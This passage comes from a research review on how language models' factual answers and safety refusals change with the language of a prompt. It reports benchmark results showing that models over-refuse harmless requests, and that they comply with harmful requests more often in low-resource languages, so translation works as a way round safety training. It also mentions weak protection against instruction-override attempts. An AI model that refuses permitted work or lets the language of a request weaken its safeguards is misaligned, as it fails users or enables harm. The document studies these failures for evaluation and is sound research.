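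The limit applies only to the kind of questions the tester sampled. It doesn't extend from school geography to medical advice, or from short, well-formed questions to the rambling messages people actually send. The samples must also be independent. Thirty questions in ten languages each give far less information than 300 separate questions, because a question that causes trouble in one language is likely to cause trouble in others. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 violations in a million conversations, possibly all on the same few subjects.

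Errors in the comparison also loosen the limit. If the judge misses one real mismatch in five, 300 apparent matches support a limit of about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen examples by hand and report that the judge classified the answers correctly. By the same arithmetic, even if the judge made no errors on those 100, its true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

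### Pairs of languages and all languages at once

With more than two languages, a tester can compare the answers for every pair of languages, compare each answer with the English one, or check whether all the answers agree. Xing and colleagues average over every pair, while Gupta and colleagues compare with English. These measures can give very different results for the same answers. The table shows all three measures for one question asked in English and eleven other languages.

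| Answers to the question | All 66 pairs | 11 comparisons with English | All twelve agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| One language other than English differs | 83% | 91% | No |
| Only English differs | 83% | 0% | No |
| Six languages say one thing, six another | 45% | 45% | No |

Comparing each answer with the English one saves work, but the result depends on whether the English answer is the one that differs from the rest. This could easily happen with a question about Korean history, where the model may have learned more from Korean text.

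The average over all pairs treats the languages equally but can hide how the disagreements are spread. Suppose one model gives the same answer in eleven languages and a different one in the twelfth, on every question. A second model gives the same answer in all twelve languages on five questions out of six, and twelve different answers on the sixth. Both models average 83 per cent over pairs, but the share of questions with the same answer in all twelve languages is zero for the first and 83 per cent for the second. If the odd language is always the same one, the first model has a fault in that language that a developer could look for. The second model is probably guessing on the questions it cannot answer.

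Requiring all the languages to agree is the strictest measure and the closest to the cross-lingual requirement, but it gets harder to satisfy with each language added. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time in each language, and its errors are independent across languages, it will be right in both of two languages on 90 per cent of questions and in all of twelve languages on 54 per cent. Scores from a four-language test and a twelve-language test are therefore not comparable.

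## Factual answers that change with the language

Every study of factual questions described here finds that language models answer some of them differently in different languages. It is less clear how much the problem has shrunk in larger models, or at what point a model that can state a fact in German fails to give it in Japanese.

### Early results and the effect of size

An early test measured consistency within each language. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, had mBERT and XLM-R complete paraphrases such as "Albert Einstein was born in ..." and "Albert Einstein is originally from ..." in 46 languages. On average, each model gave matching completions for 43 per cent of the pairs. mBERT scored 53 per cent in English, one of the best languages, and 52 per cent in Japanese. But only 10 per cent of the Japanese pairs both matched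 and were correct, partly because the model kept producing the same common word. A model this sensitive to phrasing cannot be expected to give the same answers when the prompt is translated.

The following year, Qi and colleagues compared languages directly, and model size seemed to make little difference to consistency. BLOOM-3b, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), had an average RankC of 25 per cent, only about 2 points above that of a version less than a fifth its size. The researchers warned that inconsistency might remain in much larger models.

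In 2025, Mishra and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gave more consistent answers across languages. The correlation between model size and $\kappa_p$, the measure of consistency they used, was 0.79.

The two studies used different models, tasks and measures. The BLOOM models completed sentences from lists of about ten candidates and were right on average 21 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on their size. Mishra and colleagues gave four-option multiple-choice exam questions to mostly newer models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. A model can work out some of those answers, especially in mathematics, without recalling a particular fact, and agreement was indeed highest in scientific and technical subjects. Of the two studies' measures, only $\kappa_p$ takes accuracy into account.

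The early result therefore provides little evidence about current models. It came from four weak models that barely differed in accuracy, so any effect of size would have been hard to detect. But eight models from two families are also limited evidence, and a correlation does not show how much a further increase in size would help.

### Facts recorded in one language

Well-known facts are a poor test of whether a model transfers knowledge between languages. If its training data includes, in twelve languages, the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model can answer consistently in all twelve without any transfer.

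In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model had probably been trained on in only one language. They sampled 100 articles per language from the July 2023 Wikipedias in 12 languages, choosing articles that had no equivalent in the other eleven. Gemini wrote a question from the opening sentences of each article. Annotators discarded general-knowledge questions and questions that made no sense without the article. They also added context for foreign readers, so that a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" specified the Israeli version. The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. A typical question would be who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

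The design assumes that a language without an article also has little other text about the subject. That assumption is reasonable but hard to check, because the companies don't publish their training data. Goldman and colleagues also tested the models on 964 questions from widely read articles that were missing in at least one of the languages. The results were similar, and the best and worst models were the same.

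The models had to answer from memory, and Goldman and colleagues calculated two scores. Overall success is the share of cases a model gets right in both the source language (the one with the article) and the language being tested. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the language being tested, counting only those the model got right in the source language. The table also includes the model's accuracy in the source language, which equals overall success divided by the transfer score.

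| Model | Right in the source language | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Out of every 100 cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro failed 36 in the source language. It answered another 22 correctly in the source language but incorrectly in the other language, which clearly violates the cross-lingual requirement. Some of the 36 may also be violations, because the model could have made different mistakes in the two languages.

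Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to newer models in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had an overall success rate of about 51 per cent, and the smaller GPT-5 mini had 29 per cent. The marking may have differed, so the improvement on the earlier 41.6 per cent is approximate. Later models may do better.

Facts transferred most easily between languages that share a script. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer scores ranged from 23.5 per cent for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100 per cent for German facts in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. Qi and colleagues had seen a similar effect of script in older models. Transfer also depended on direction, as facts from Hindi transferred to the other languages 79 per cent of the time, but facts from the other languages transferred to Hindi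 only 60 per cent of the time. The scores for single pairs rest on few questions (only 16 had German as their source), so the general pattern is more reliable than the extremes.

ECLeKTic also helps explain the conflicting results on size. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 points. Beyond 14 billion, the larger models improved mainly by knowing more facts in the source language. Mishra and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, the range in which transfer was still improving quickly.

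### Facts recorded in many languages

CLIKE (Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing) is a benchmark of more widely recorded facts. Each fact comes from the database Wikidata and links a subject to an object, as "capital" links Canada to Ottawa. The model has to complete a sentence that leaves out the object, in up to 13 languages. Diskind and colleagues used about 2,000 of the benchmark's entities, for about 18,000 queries. They report that Wikipedia covers all of these facts in every language they tested.

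The models nevertheless had stored facts that they could not produce in the language of the question. Reasoning in another language of the model's choice raised accuracy on CLIKE by 16 points, compared with 7 points for reasoning in the language of the question. The gains on ECLeKTic were almost the same, at 15 and 6 points. If the main obstacle were a lack of text in the language of the question, reasoning in another language should have helped much less on CLIKE than on ECLeKTic. However, a model may not learn a fact from a passing mention in a short article, so uneven training text could still play some part.

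*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* tests 30 openly downloadable models on everyday knowledge. The models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the quiz has 3,300 multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering 110 topics. On average, the models got 51 per cent right in English and in French, 47 per cent in Italian, 46 per cent in German and Spanish, and 45 per cent in Dutch. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. All six languages are European and high-resource, and they share a script, so the differences would probably be larger in a more varied set.

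Larger models scored higher, but the gap between their best and worst languages did not shrink. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 52 per cent in its best language and 44 per cent in its worst. With 70 billion, it scored 66 and 58 per cent, the same gap of 8 points. For Apertus, another family in the study, the gap grew from 4 points to 7. This growth does not prove that larger models are less consistent, because a weak model scores close to the guessing rate in every language, which leaves little room for a gap. But a larger model can learn more trivia without learning it equally well in every language.

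### Where a known fact gets lost

One explanation is that a model learns a fact from text in one language and stores it in a form it can't retrieve when asked in another. Qi and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they edited new facts into a model in English. In a small sample, each new fact carried over only to languages that already had a high RankC with English.

The amount of text in a language is a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly in it, though. One ECLeKTic question, originally in Hindi, asks which part of a goddess's body fell at a place called Pavagadh. Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet the question got correct answers in almost every language. More generally, the number of languages in which a name appeared on the web was a weak predictor of the number in which a model answered correctly. A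 model can therefore answer correctly in a language in which it has probably never seen the name.

Another explanation is that the fact is within reach, but the question fails to bring it to mind. Goldman and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help given | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
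| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
| The name of the source language and the title of the article | 75.8% |
| The relevant text, in the source language | 96.0% |

Naming the source language gives the model no information about the subject, so the extra correct answers must have come from memory. The title is weaker evidence because it may sometimes reveal the answer, as it would for Tobias Meister.

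Names seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy. Piratla and colleagues translated the questions but kept the names in their original spelling, which removed 60 to 70 per cent of the drop for the Gemini 2.0 models. This helps diagnose the problem but doesn't fix it, since someone asking in Japanese is unlikely to type a Hindi name in Hindi script. The difficulty with names may also explain why sharing a script helps. A Portuguese name usually looks the same in an Indonesian question, but in a Japanese question it has to be written in different characters, and the model may not recognise it.

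### Losing the answer on the way out

A model might also recall the fact correctly but lose it while putting the answer into words. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for this in LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. These models process text through a series of layers. Each layer revises a long list of numbers, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts an earlier layer's numbers into words as if the model had stopped there. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers favoured "Ottawa", in English, but the final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto.

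They then followed 2,619 facts through the layers, in 12 languages for LLaMA2 and 7 for BLOOM. In LLaMA2, the correct answer began to rise among the candidates at around layer 12, in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28, the English word fell while the one in the question's language kept rising. The numbers for the same fact in two languages were most alike in the middle layers, even for English and Arabic. LLaMA2's middle layers mostly produced English words, but BLOOM's produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish and others, so the shared form does not have to be English. When the final answer was wrong, the correct one had usually still risen in the middle layers before a wrong one overtook it near the end.

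Wang and colleagues tested whether the last layers were responsible by replacing them with a simple linear function, fitted separately for each language on examples that the model had answered correctly. LLaMA2's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent and BLOOM's from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent, and both models became more consistent. This is good evidence that the last layers cause some of the errors. However, each model's errors fell by only about 15 per cent on net, so most of them either had another cause or needed a more complicated repair.

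Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that the answer is already present. They took the top-ranked word from the layer where the linear function starts and translated it into the language of the question, which gave the correct answer only 14 per cent of the time for LLaMA2 and 16 per cent for BLOOM. The change of language had already begun by that layer, so an earlier layer might have given better results.

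Both models are small and old, and nearly 90 per cent of LLaMA2's training text was English. Newer models may lose fewer answers at this stage. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had the relevant text in the source language, it answered correctly in the other language 96 per cent of the time, so it could generally express an answer once it had found one. (Copying a name from a text may be easier than spelling a half-remembered one.)

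Answers about dates also change with the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered in Hindi that the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, but it was often wrong when Piratla and colleagues asked in Hebrew. A failure to find the right Hebrew word can't explain these errors, because a year is usually written with the same digits in every language.

### Scattered errors and steady errors

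A single wrong answer in one language does not show whether the model would usually get the question wrong in that language. Piratla and colleagues distinguish unbiased error, where the model's most likely answer is the same in both languages but less probable in one, from biased error, where the most likely answer differs between them.

In their account of unbiased error, a model that gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ in the source language gives it in the other language with probability

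$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j^{\gamma}}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Liu and colleagues apply this kind of power to their round-trip distribution, and a smaller $\gamma$ reduces the top answer's lead. The table gives an invented example in which A is the correct answer and $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the unbiased case.

| | A | B | C | Matches one answer in the source language | Most common of many answers |
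|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source language | 80% | 15% | 5% | | A |
| Other language, unbiased error | 59% | 26% | 15% | 52% of the time | A |
| Other language, biased error | 20% | 60% | 20% | 26% of the time | B |

If the tester collects only one answer in each language, the answers will often disagree in both the unbiased and biased cases. If the tester collects many answers in each language and compares the most common ones, the disagreement disappears in the unbiased case but appears every time in the biased one.

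Piratla and colleagues applied this idea to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their experiment, described earlier under the study's previous title, averaging up to ten responses brought answers in different languages closer together. They estimate that error is unbiased for about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic examples and about 95 per cent of examples in a version of MMLU that mixes languages within each question.

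The first estimate is probably too high as a description of the errors, because it includes examples on which the languages agreed from the start. Suppose two languages agree on 70 questions out of 100 at first and on 90 after averaging. This method would count 90 per cent of the examples as unbiased, even though 10 of the 30 original disagreements would remain. The ECLeKTic estimate also depends on embeddings, which can miss real differences between answers.

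Piratla and colleagues also tested whether the languages agree more often when the model is more confident in the source language. If error is unbiased, high confidence in the source language should produce fairly high confidence in the other. With two possible answers and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, 99 per cent confidence in the source language becomes 91 per cent in the other, while 70 per cent becomes 60. They asked the model questions about years, took the most common of ten answers in each language, and found that the languages agreed more often when the source answers varied less. This fits their account, but it would also happen if the model had read about the best-known facts in more languages.

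Chance also affects ECLeKTic's transfer score, which is calculated only on questions that the model has already answered correctly in the source language. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right in that language and has a 50 per cent chance of getting each of the others right. On the first attempt, it will answer about 75 per cent correctly. If a tester repeats only the questions it got right, in the same language, the model will answer about 83 per cent of them correctly. A transfer score of 65 per cent would then be about 18 points below the model's score without a change of language, although it is 35 points below a perfect score.

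A model that always picks its most probable next word can repeat one wrong answer instead of giving varied ones. With this setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time to the question about Kreeda Bharti. At its normal setting, its answers averaged 1991.7, much closer to the correct year of 1992, though 1992 may not have been the most common answer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations could account for scattered answers. If the model identifies a name only weakly, it might retrieve the fact on some attempts and not on others. An unreliable final stage could also produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Piratla and colleagues say they do not know what causes the variation. Their evidence does count against completely separate stores of facts for each language, because a model with no access to the fact should not favour the right answer.

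Most tests require the reply to be in the language of the question, so they can't show whether the model failed to recall the fact or failed to express it. Varying the question language and the reply language separately would help. The table shows the expected results for a fact that the model gets right in German, if only recall or only expression fails.

| Language of the question | Language of the reply | If recall fails in Japanese | If expression fails in Japanese |
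|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | Right | Right |
| German | Japanese | Right | Wrong |
| Japanese | German | Wrong | Right |
| Japanese | Japanese | Wrong | Wrong |

The usual tests cover only the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same results. The second row is the most useful, because in the third an instruction to reply in German might itself help the model recall the fact, as naming the source language did for Gemini. The tester should also repeat each question many times, to see whether the right answer is still the most common one where the model often fails.

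To measure how much the training text matters, researchers need to control it. They could train a model on invented facts, giving some in German only and others in both German and Japanese, and then ask about all of them in Japanese. If the model failed equally often on both groups, missing Japanese text would not be the cause. Checking which languages have a Wikipedia article on a fact is only a rough substitute, because facts with articles in many languages also tend to be better known.

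The existing evidence suggests a mixture of causes. For local facts, problems with recall seem to matter most, since restoring the original names removed most of the drop in accuracy. The final layers cause some errors on more common facts, at least in small models. These findings come from different models and questions, so they can't show how much each cause contributes in any one current model.

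### When documents in two languages disagree

Many chat systems now search for documents before they answer, so they rely less on memory. But the documents may be in several languages and may be inconsistent. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that editors had added to Wikipedia in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but that were missing from the matching English article. They built a benchmark of about 12,000 questions and answers on these facts, with versions in English and in the language of the edit.

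Each model received both articles in random order, and only the language of the question changed. To rule out answers from memory, Ki and colleagues used only facts more recent than the model's training data and removed any question the model could answer correctly without the articles.

When the English article lacked the fact, the language of the question made little or no difference to five of the eight models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They generally found the fact in the other article. The other three, all openly downloadable models with 8 billion parameters, were 12 to 18 points less accurate when the question was in English.

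Ki and colleagues then changed the English article so that it contradicted the other one, for instance on a date or a name. All eight models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 56 percentage points more often when the question was in the other article's language than when it was in English. The models showed the same preference when they worked with a search component.

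Swapping the articles' roles reversed the pattern. When the English article had the original fact and the other-language article had the altered one, GPT-5.5 gave the original fact in 76.5 per cent of its answers to English questions and 20.4 per cent of its answers to questions in the other language. The model had the same documents in both cases, yet its answer depended on the language of the question for at least 56 in every hundred questions, a difference too large to be due to chance.

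Failure to understand the other language doesn't explain this inconsistency, because the same models readily used the foreign article when the English one lacked the answer. The inconsistency isn't exactly a factual error either, since nothing in the documents shows which one is right. The language of a reader's question is no evidence of what happened, though she may reasonably prefer a source she can check in her own language. Ki and colleagues argue that the model should point out the conflict, which it could do equally well in any language.

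They also looked for the source of the preference in the three smaller models by switching off the eight attention heads that seemed most responsible in each. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The difference between languages fell by only about 5 points, from about 60, while switching off eight random heads reduced it by 1 or 2 points. The preference therefore probably depends on many parts of the model.

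Training text contains conflicting accounts too. Russian sources are more likely to credit Popov with inventing the radio, and a model might favour what it learned from them when the question is in Russian, much as these models favoured supplied documents in the question's language. Ki and colleagues excluded facts that the models had memorised, so their experiment did not test this.

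## Refusals and other safety answers across languages

More agreement between languages is usually an improvement when a factual question has one correct answer. Agreement alone is worth little for harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything or nothing is perfectly consistent. A refusal gap is the difference between languages in how often a model refuses the same harmful request. A developer could close this gap by making the model refuse less in English.

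### Two one-sided conditions

A better requirement has two parts. If $q_\ell$ is the version of a request $q$ in language $\ell$, then in every language:

$$q \text{ is harmful} \;\Rightarrow\; f(q_\ell) \text{ is a refusal}$$

$$q \text{ is harmless} \;\Rightarrow\; f(q_\ell) \text{ is a useful answer}$$

A model that meets both conditions, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, will refuse the same requests in every language, so consistency need not be a separate requirement. Each condition compares a reply with a fixed standard rather than with the reply in another language. A single reply can therefore show a violation, whereas the cross-lingual requirement needs two. Testing the conditions does require someone to label each request as harmful or harmless. A faithful translation usually has the same label as the original, except where laws differ between countries.

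Comparing languages still helps find the causes of failures. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Khmer, its training evidently covered that request, and the change of language probably caused the failure.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The score, called selectivity, is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses minus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model scores 100 points, and a model that refuses every request, or none, scores zero.

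### Refusals, useful answers and garbled replies

A model that barely understands a language may produce repetition, nonsense or an answer to a different question. Many tests would group these replies with ordinary answers, because they sort replies only into refusals and everything else. Vij and colleagues report that such replies were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili in the safety institutes' joint exercise, and that annotators had to add a "not applicable" category for cases that fitted neither label.

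Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, use three labels for replies to harmful requests in English and seven African languages. A reply is a harmful answer if it substantively does what the request asks, a refusal if it explicitly declines, and a deflection if it does neither. The table shows how the percentage of replies with each label changes from English to the African languages for five of the models they tested.

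| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 → 38.1 | 56.3 → 17.8 | 3.8 → 44.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4 | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Grok 4 | 23.1 → 9.0 | 72.1 → 78.7 | 4.8 → 12.3 |

Refusals fell by about 38 points for both GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but half of Claude Haiku 4.5's lost refusals became harmful answers, while all of GPT-3.5's became deflections. A tester who recorded only refusals would miss this difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "not refused" rate nearly doubled, from 24 to 46 per cent, although its harmful answers rose by only 0.3 points.

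Counting deflections as safe would have the opposite effect, making GPT-3.5 look slightly safer in African languages than in English because it so often failed to follow the request. Its successors understand these languages better, which also makes them better able to fulfil harmful requests. For harmless requests, a garbled reply is a failure under either count, since the user gets no help.

Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22 per cent of the harmful requests in English, a language it certainly understands, so some of the replies labelled as deflections were probably safe ones that changed the subject. The joint exercise found that models avoid direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which its contributors attributed to politeness in those cultures. A grader looking for an explicit "no" could easily miss a polite refusal.

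Some harmful requests also require more skill in the language than a weak model has. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) began with 100 requests and dropped the 25 about copyright because replies to them turned out to measure capability instead of safety. If a model can't produce the text of a song in Yoruba, its failure to do so isn't evidence of safety.

### Refusal rates by language

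Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* provides the largest set of parallel figures from 2026, using an extension of PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful and harmless English prompts with machine translations. It tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages, which it grouped into tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1 per cent of the archive, and low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1 per cent. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

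| Model | High-resource | Middle tier | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |

The models still answered most harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they had not simply stopped responding to instructions. But their refusal rate rose from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent for harmless prompts and fell by half for harmful ones.

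A tester needs to measure refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5 per cent of harmful prompts, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8 per cent of harmless ones, so its selectivity was under 4 points. In Amharic it refused 4.4 per cent of harmful prompts and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones, slightly worse than choosing at random.

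The tiers have some large exceptions. Llama refused only 57 per cent of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, compared with 92.7 per cent in English. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2 per cent of harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The amount of web text in a language is a useful guide to refusal rates, but the developer's choice of safety training data probably matters too.

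Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages to PolyRefuse and tested a larger Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The model failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of harmful prompts in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 61.5 per cent in Yoruba, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik. Belarusian's closeness to Russian may have helped the model refuse more often in that language.

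All these figures count refusals, so they don't show how often the models gave real help. *A Translational Note* counted unsafe replies from the same Llama model. Llama gave none to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 to the 375 translated requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3 per cent. By the rule of thumb for tests with no violations, the true English rate could be as high as 4 per cent, so the gap is probably real. In Swahili, Llama gave unsafe replies to 8 of 75 requests, or 10.7 per cent, whereas on PolyRefuse it failed to refuse 61 per cent. The prompts and graders differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that many replies PolyRefuse counts as "not refused" would be of little use to a criminal.

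### A small West African test

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West Africa, reports a similar decline in a more capable model. Given 14 harmful prompts per language, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala, which has about two million speakers.

With so few prompts, these rates are very rough. Five refusals out of 14, or 36 per cent, is compatible with a true rate from about 13 to 65 per cent. The fall from English to Igala is unlikely to be chance, but the order of the four African languages could easily change if the test were repeated. The English prompts were also blunter than the others, which Faruna composed separately in each language, so the comparison mixes the effect of language with the effect of wording.

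Faruna summarises the loss of refusals with the formula

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{R_\ell}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

where $R_\ell$ is the refusal rate in language $\ell$. For Igala this gives $1 - 35/90 \approx 0.61$. The published value is 0.55, which is the plain difference between 0.90 and 0.35, and the values for the other languages are plain differences too. The refusal rates themselves are safer to quote.

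### The joint government test

The safety institutes' exercise found a smaller gap. Its main measure was the share of acceptable (safe and relevant) replies, with people making the final judgement on each. For both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, every language came within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese, like Kiswahili, lagged behind English. Protection was weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions and strongest against violations of intellectual property.

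This conflicts with PolyRefuse less than it seems to. The smaller Gemma 2 model refused 86.2 per cent of PolyRefuse's harmful prompts in Swahili and 97.9 per cent in English. The largest drops on PolyRefuse were in other models or in languages, such as Amharic and Burmese, that the joint exercise did not include. The joint exercise also used some harmless prompts, and a safe reply could be acceptable without being a refusal, so its measure is more forgiving than a count of refusals.

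The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also acknowledges the problem. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the joint exercise among the evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

PolyRefuse is an easy test of the condition on harmless requests, because its harmless prompts come from a collection of general instructions that a cautious model has no reason to refuse. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, mostly happens with requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the earlier question about stopping a child process.

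*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a benchmark built around such resemblances. Each harmful request is paired with harmless versions that keep its sentence frame but replace the words that make it harmful. Because the wording is so similar, a model can't do well on both kinds of request by reacting only to how they sound overall. The evaluation starts from 200 English requests and covers 60 languages. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages, and lower is better in every column.

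| Model | Unsafe answers, English originals | Unsafe answers, translated versions | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

Olmo tied with GPT-OSS for first place in English but was the worst of the six models in translation. GPT-OSS was almost perfect on harmful requests in every language, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless twins. Qwen did well on both the harmful and the harmless versions of these requests. On a second set, built from 500 other requests in 44 languages, Qwen again gave almost no unsafe answers but refused 17 per cent of the twins.

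Llama and Gemma gave more unsafe answers in English than in translation, the reverse of the usual pattern. This may be partly because the benchmark counts only unsafe compliance, so a garbled reply in a language the model handles badly is scored as safe. The translated versions also differ from the English originals in some of their words, so language is not the only thing that changes between the columns.

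The harmless labels are less certain than the harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues asked people with safety expertise, all native or fluent speakers, to check a sample in 11 languages. These reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels but only 65 per cent of the harmless ones, often because a softened request still seemed harmful. If a third of the supposedly harmless twins deserve a refusal, GPT-OSS's refusal rate of 31.8 per cent might not be excessive. The comparison with Qwen is more reliable because both models received the same prompts, but it could mean that Qwen refuses too little. Established English tests have the same problem. In OR-Bench, a widely used collection of prompts meant to only appear toxic, a model judge classed about a fifth as really harmful.

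There is much less evidence about how over-refusal varies with language than about how refusal does. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used prompts designed to provoke over-refusal in English and five other languages, and every model it tested refused a notable share of them in every language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of harmful prompts into Spanish or Chinese. Its estimates of the effect on refusal across four models ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 points for Chinese, so translation into even a well-resourced language can affect refusal in some models. The study also ran harmless prompts to test whether the effect was specific to harmful content, but only 50 were usable in every version, too few to settle the question.

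### Literal and localised requests

A literal translation of an English request often still refers to American institutions and people. Testers can instead localise the request by replacing these references with local ones and wording it as a native speaker might. The localised request is closer to what people would ask, but it is no longer a strict translation, so a difference in refusals could come from the new content.

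The evidence on localisation is mixed. Akinode and colleagues found the fewest refusals for culturally adapted prompts, but these prompts contain more detail than the originals. The team had also filtered one large group of African prompts to remove those that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. Prompts selected this way would probably get fewer refusals in any language.

Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated and localised versions that shared a sentence frame. Localisation reduced the rate of unsafe answers for five of seven models on the smaller set of requests and for six of seven on the larger one. It raised the rate for Apertus 8B, from 10.1 to 12.2 per cent on the smaller set. When they kept the wording fixed and changed only the local references, the two versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that caused a failure in either version did so in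 both. Localised prompts therefore seem valuable mainly because they reveal failures that translated prompts miss.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, produced literal and localised versions of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the literal versions and wrote the localised ones. The researchers then calculated how likely four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were to reply with any of a list of standard refusal phrases. The average probability was 1.05 per cent for literal prompts and 1.15 per cent for localised ones, so localisation made hardly any difference. These percentages understate how often the models refuse, because a model can also decline in words that are not on the list.

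### How far to trust the graders

Oppong and colleagues chose this indirect measure because they consider model judges unreliable in these languages. Native speakers who read the outputs found repeated text, copied prompts, sudden changes of language and corrupted Amharic script. A judge model that handles Amharic poorly may not reliably detect harmful content in such replies.

Akinode and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a judge by comparing its labels for 1,500 replies in six African languages with the majority view of three native speakers. Agreement fell in the lower-resource languages and in less commonly supported scripts. They left out replies on which all three speakers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest to classify, so agreement on the full set would have been lower.

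The authors of the PolyRefuse extension checked 600 replies by hand, 100 in each low-resource language:

| | Annotators: refusal | Annotators: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 114 | 32 |
| Judge: not a refusal | 13 | 441 |

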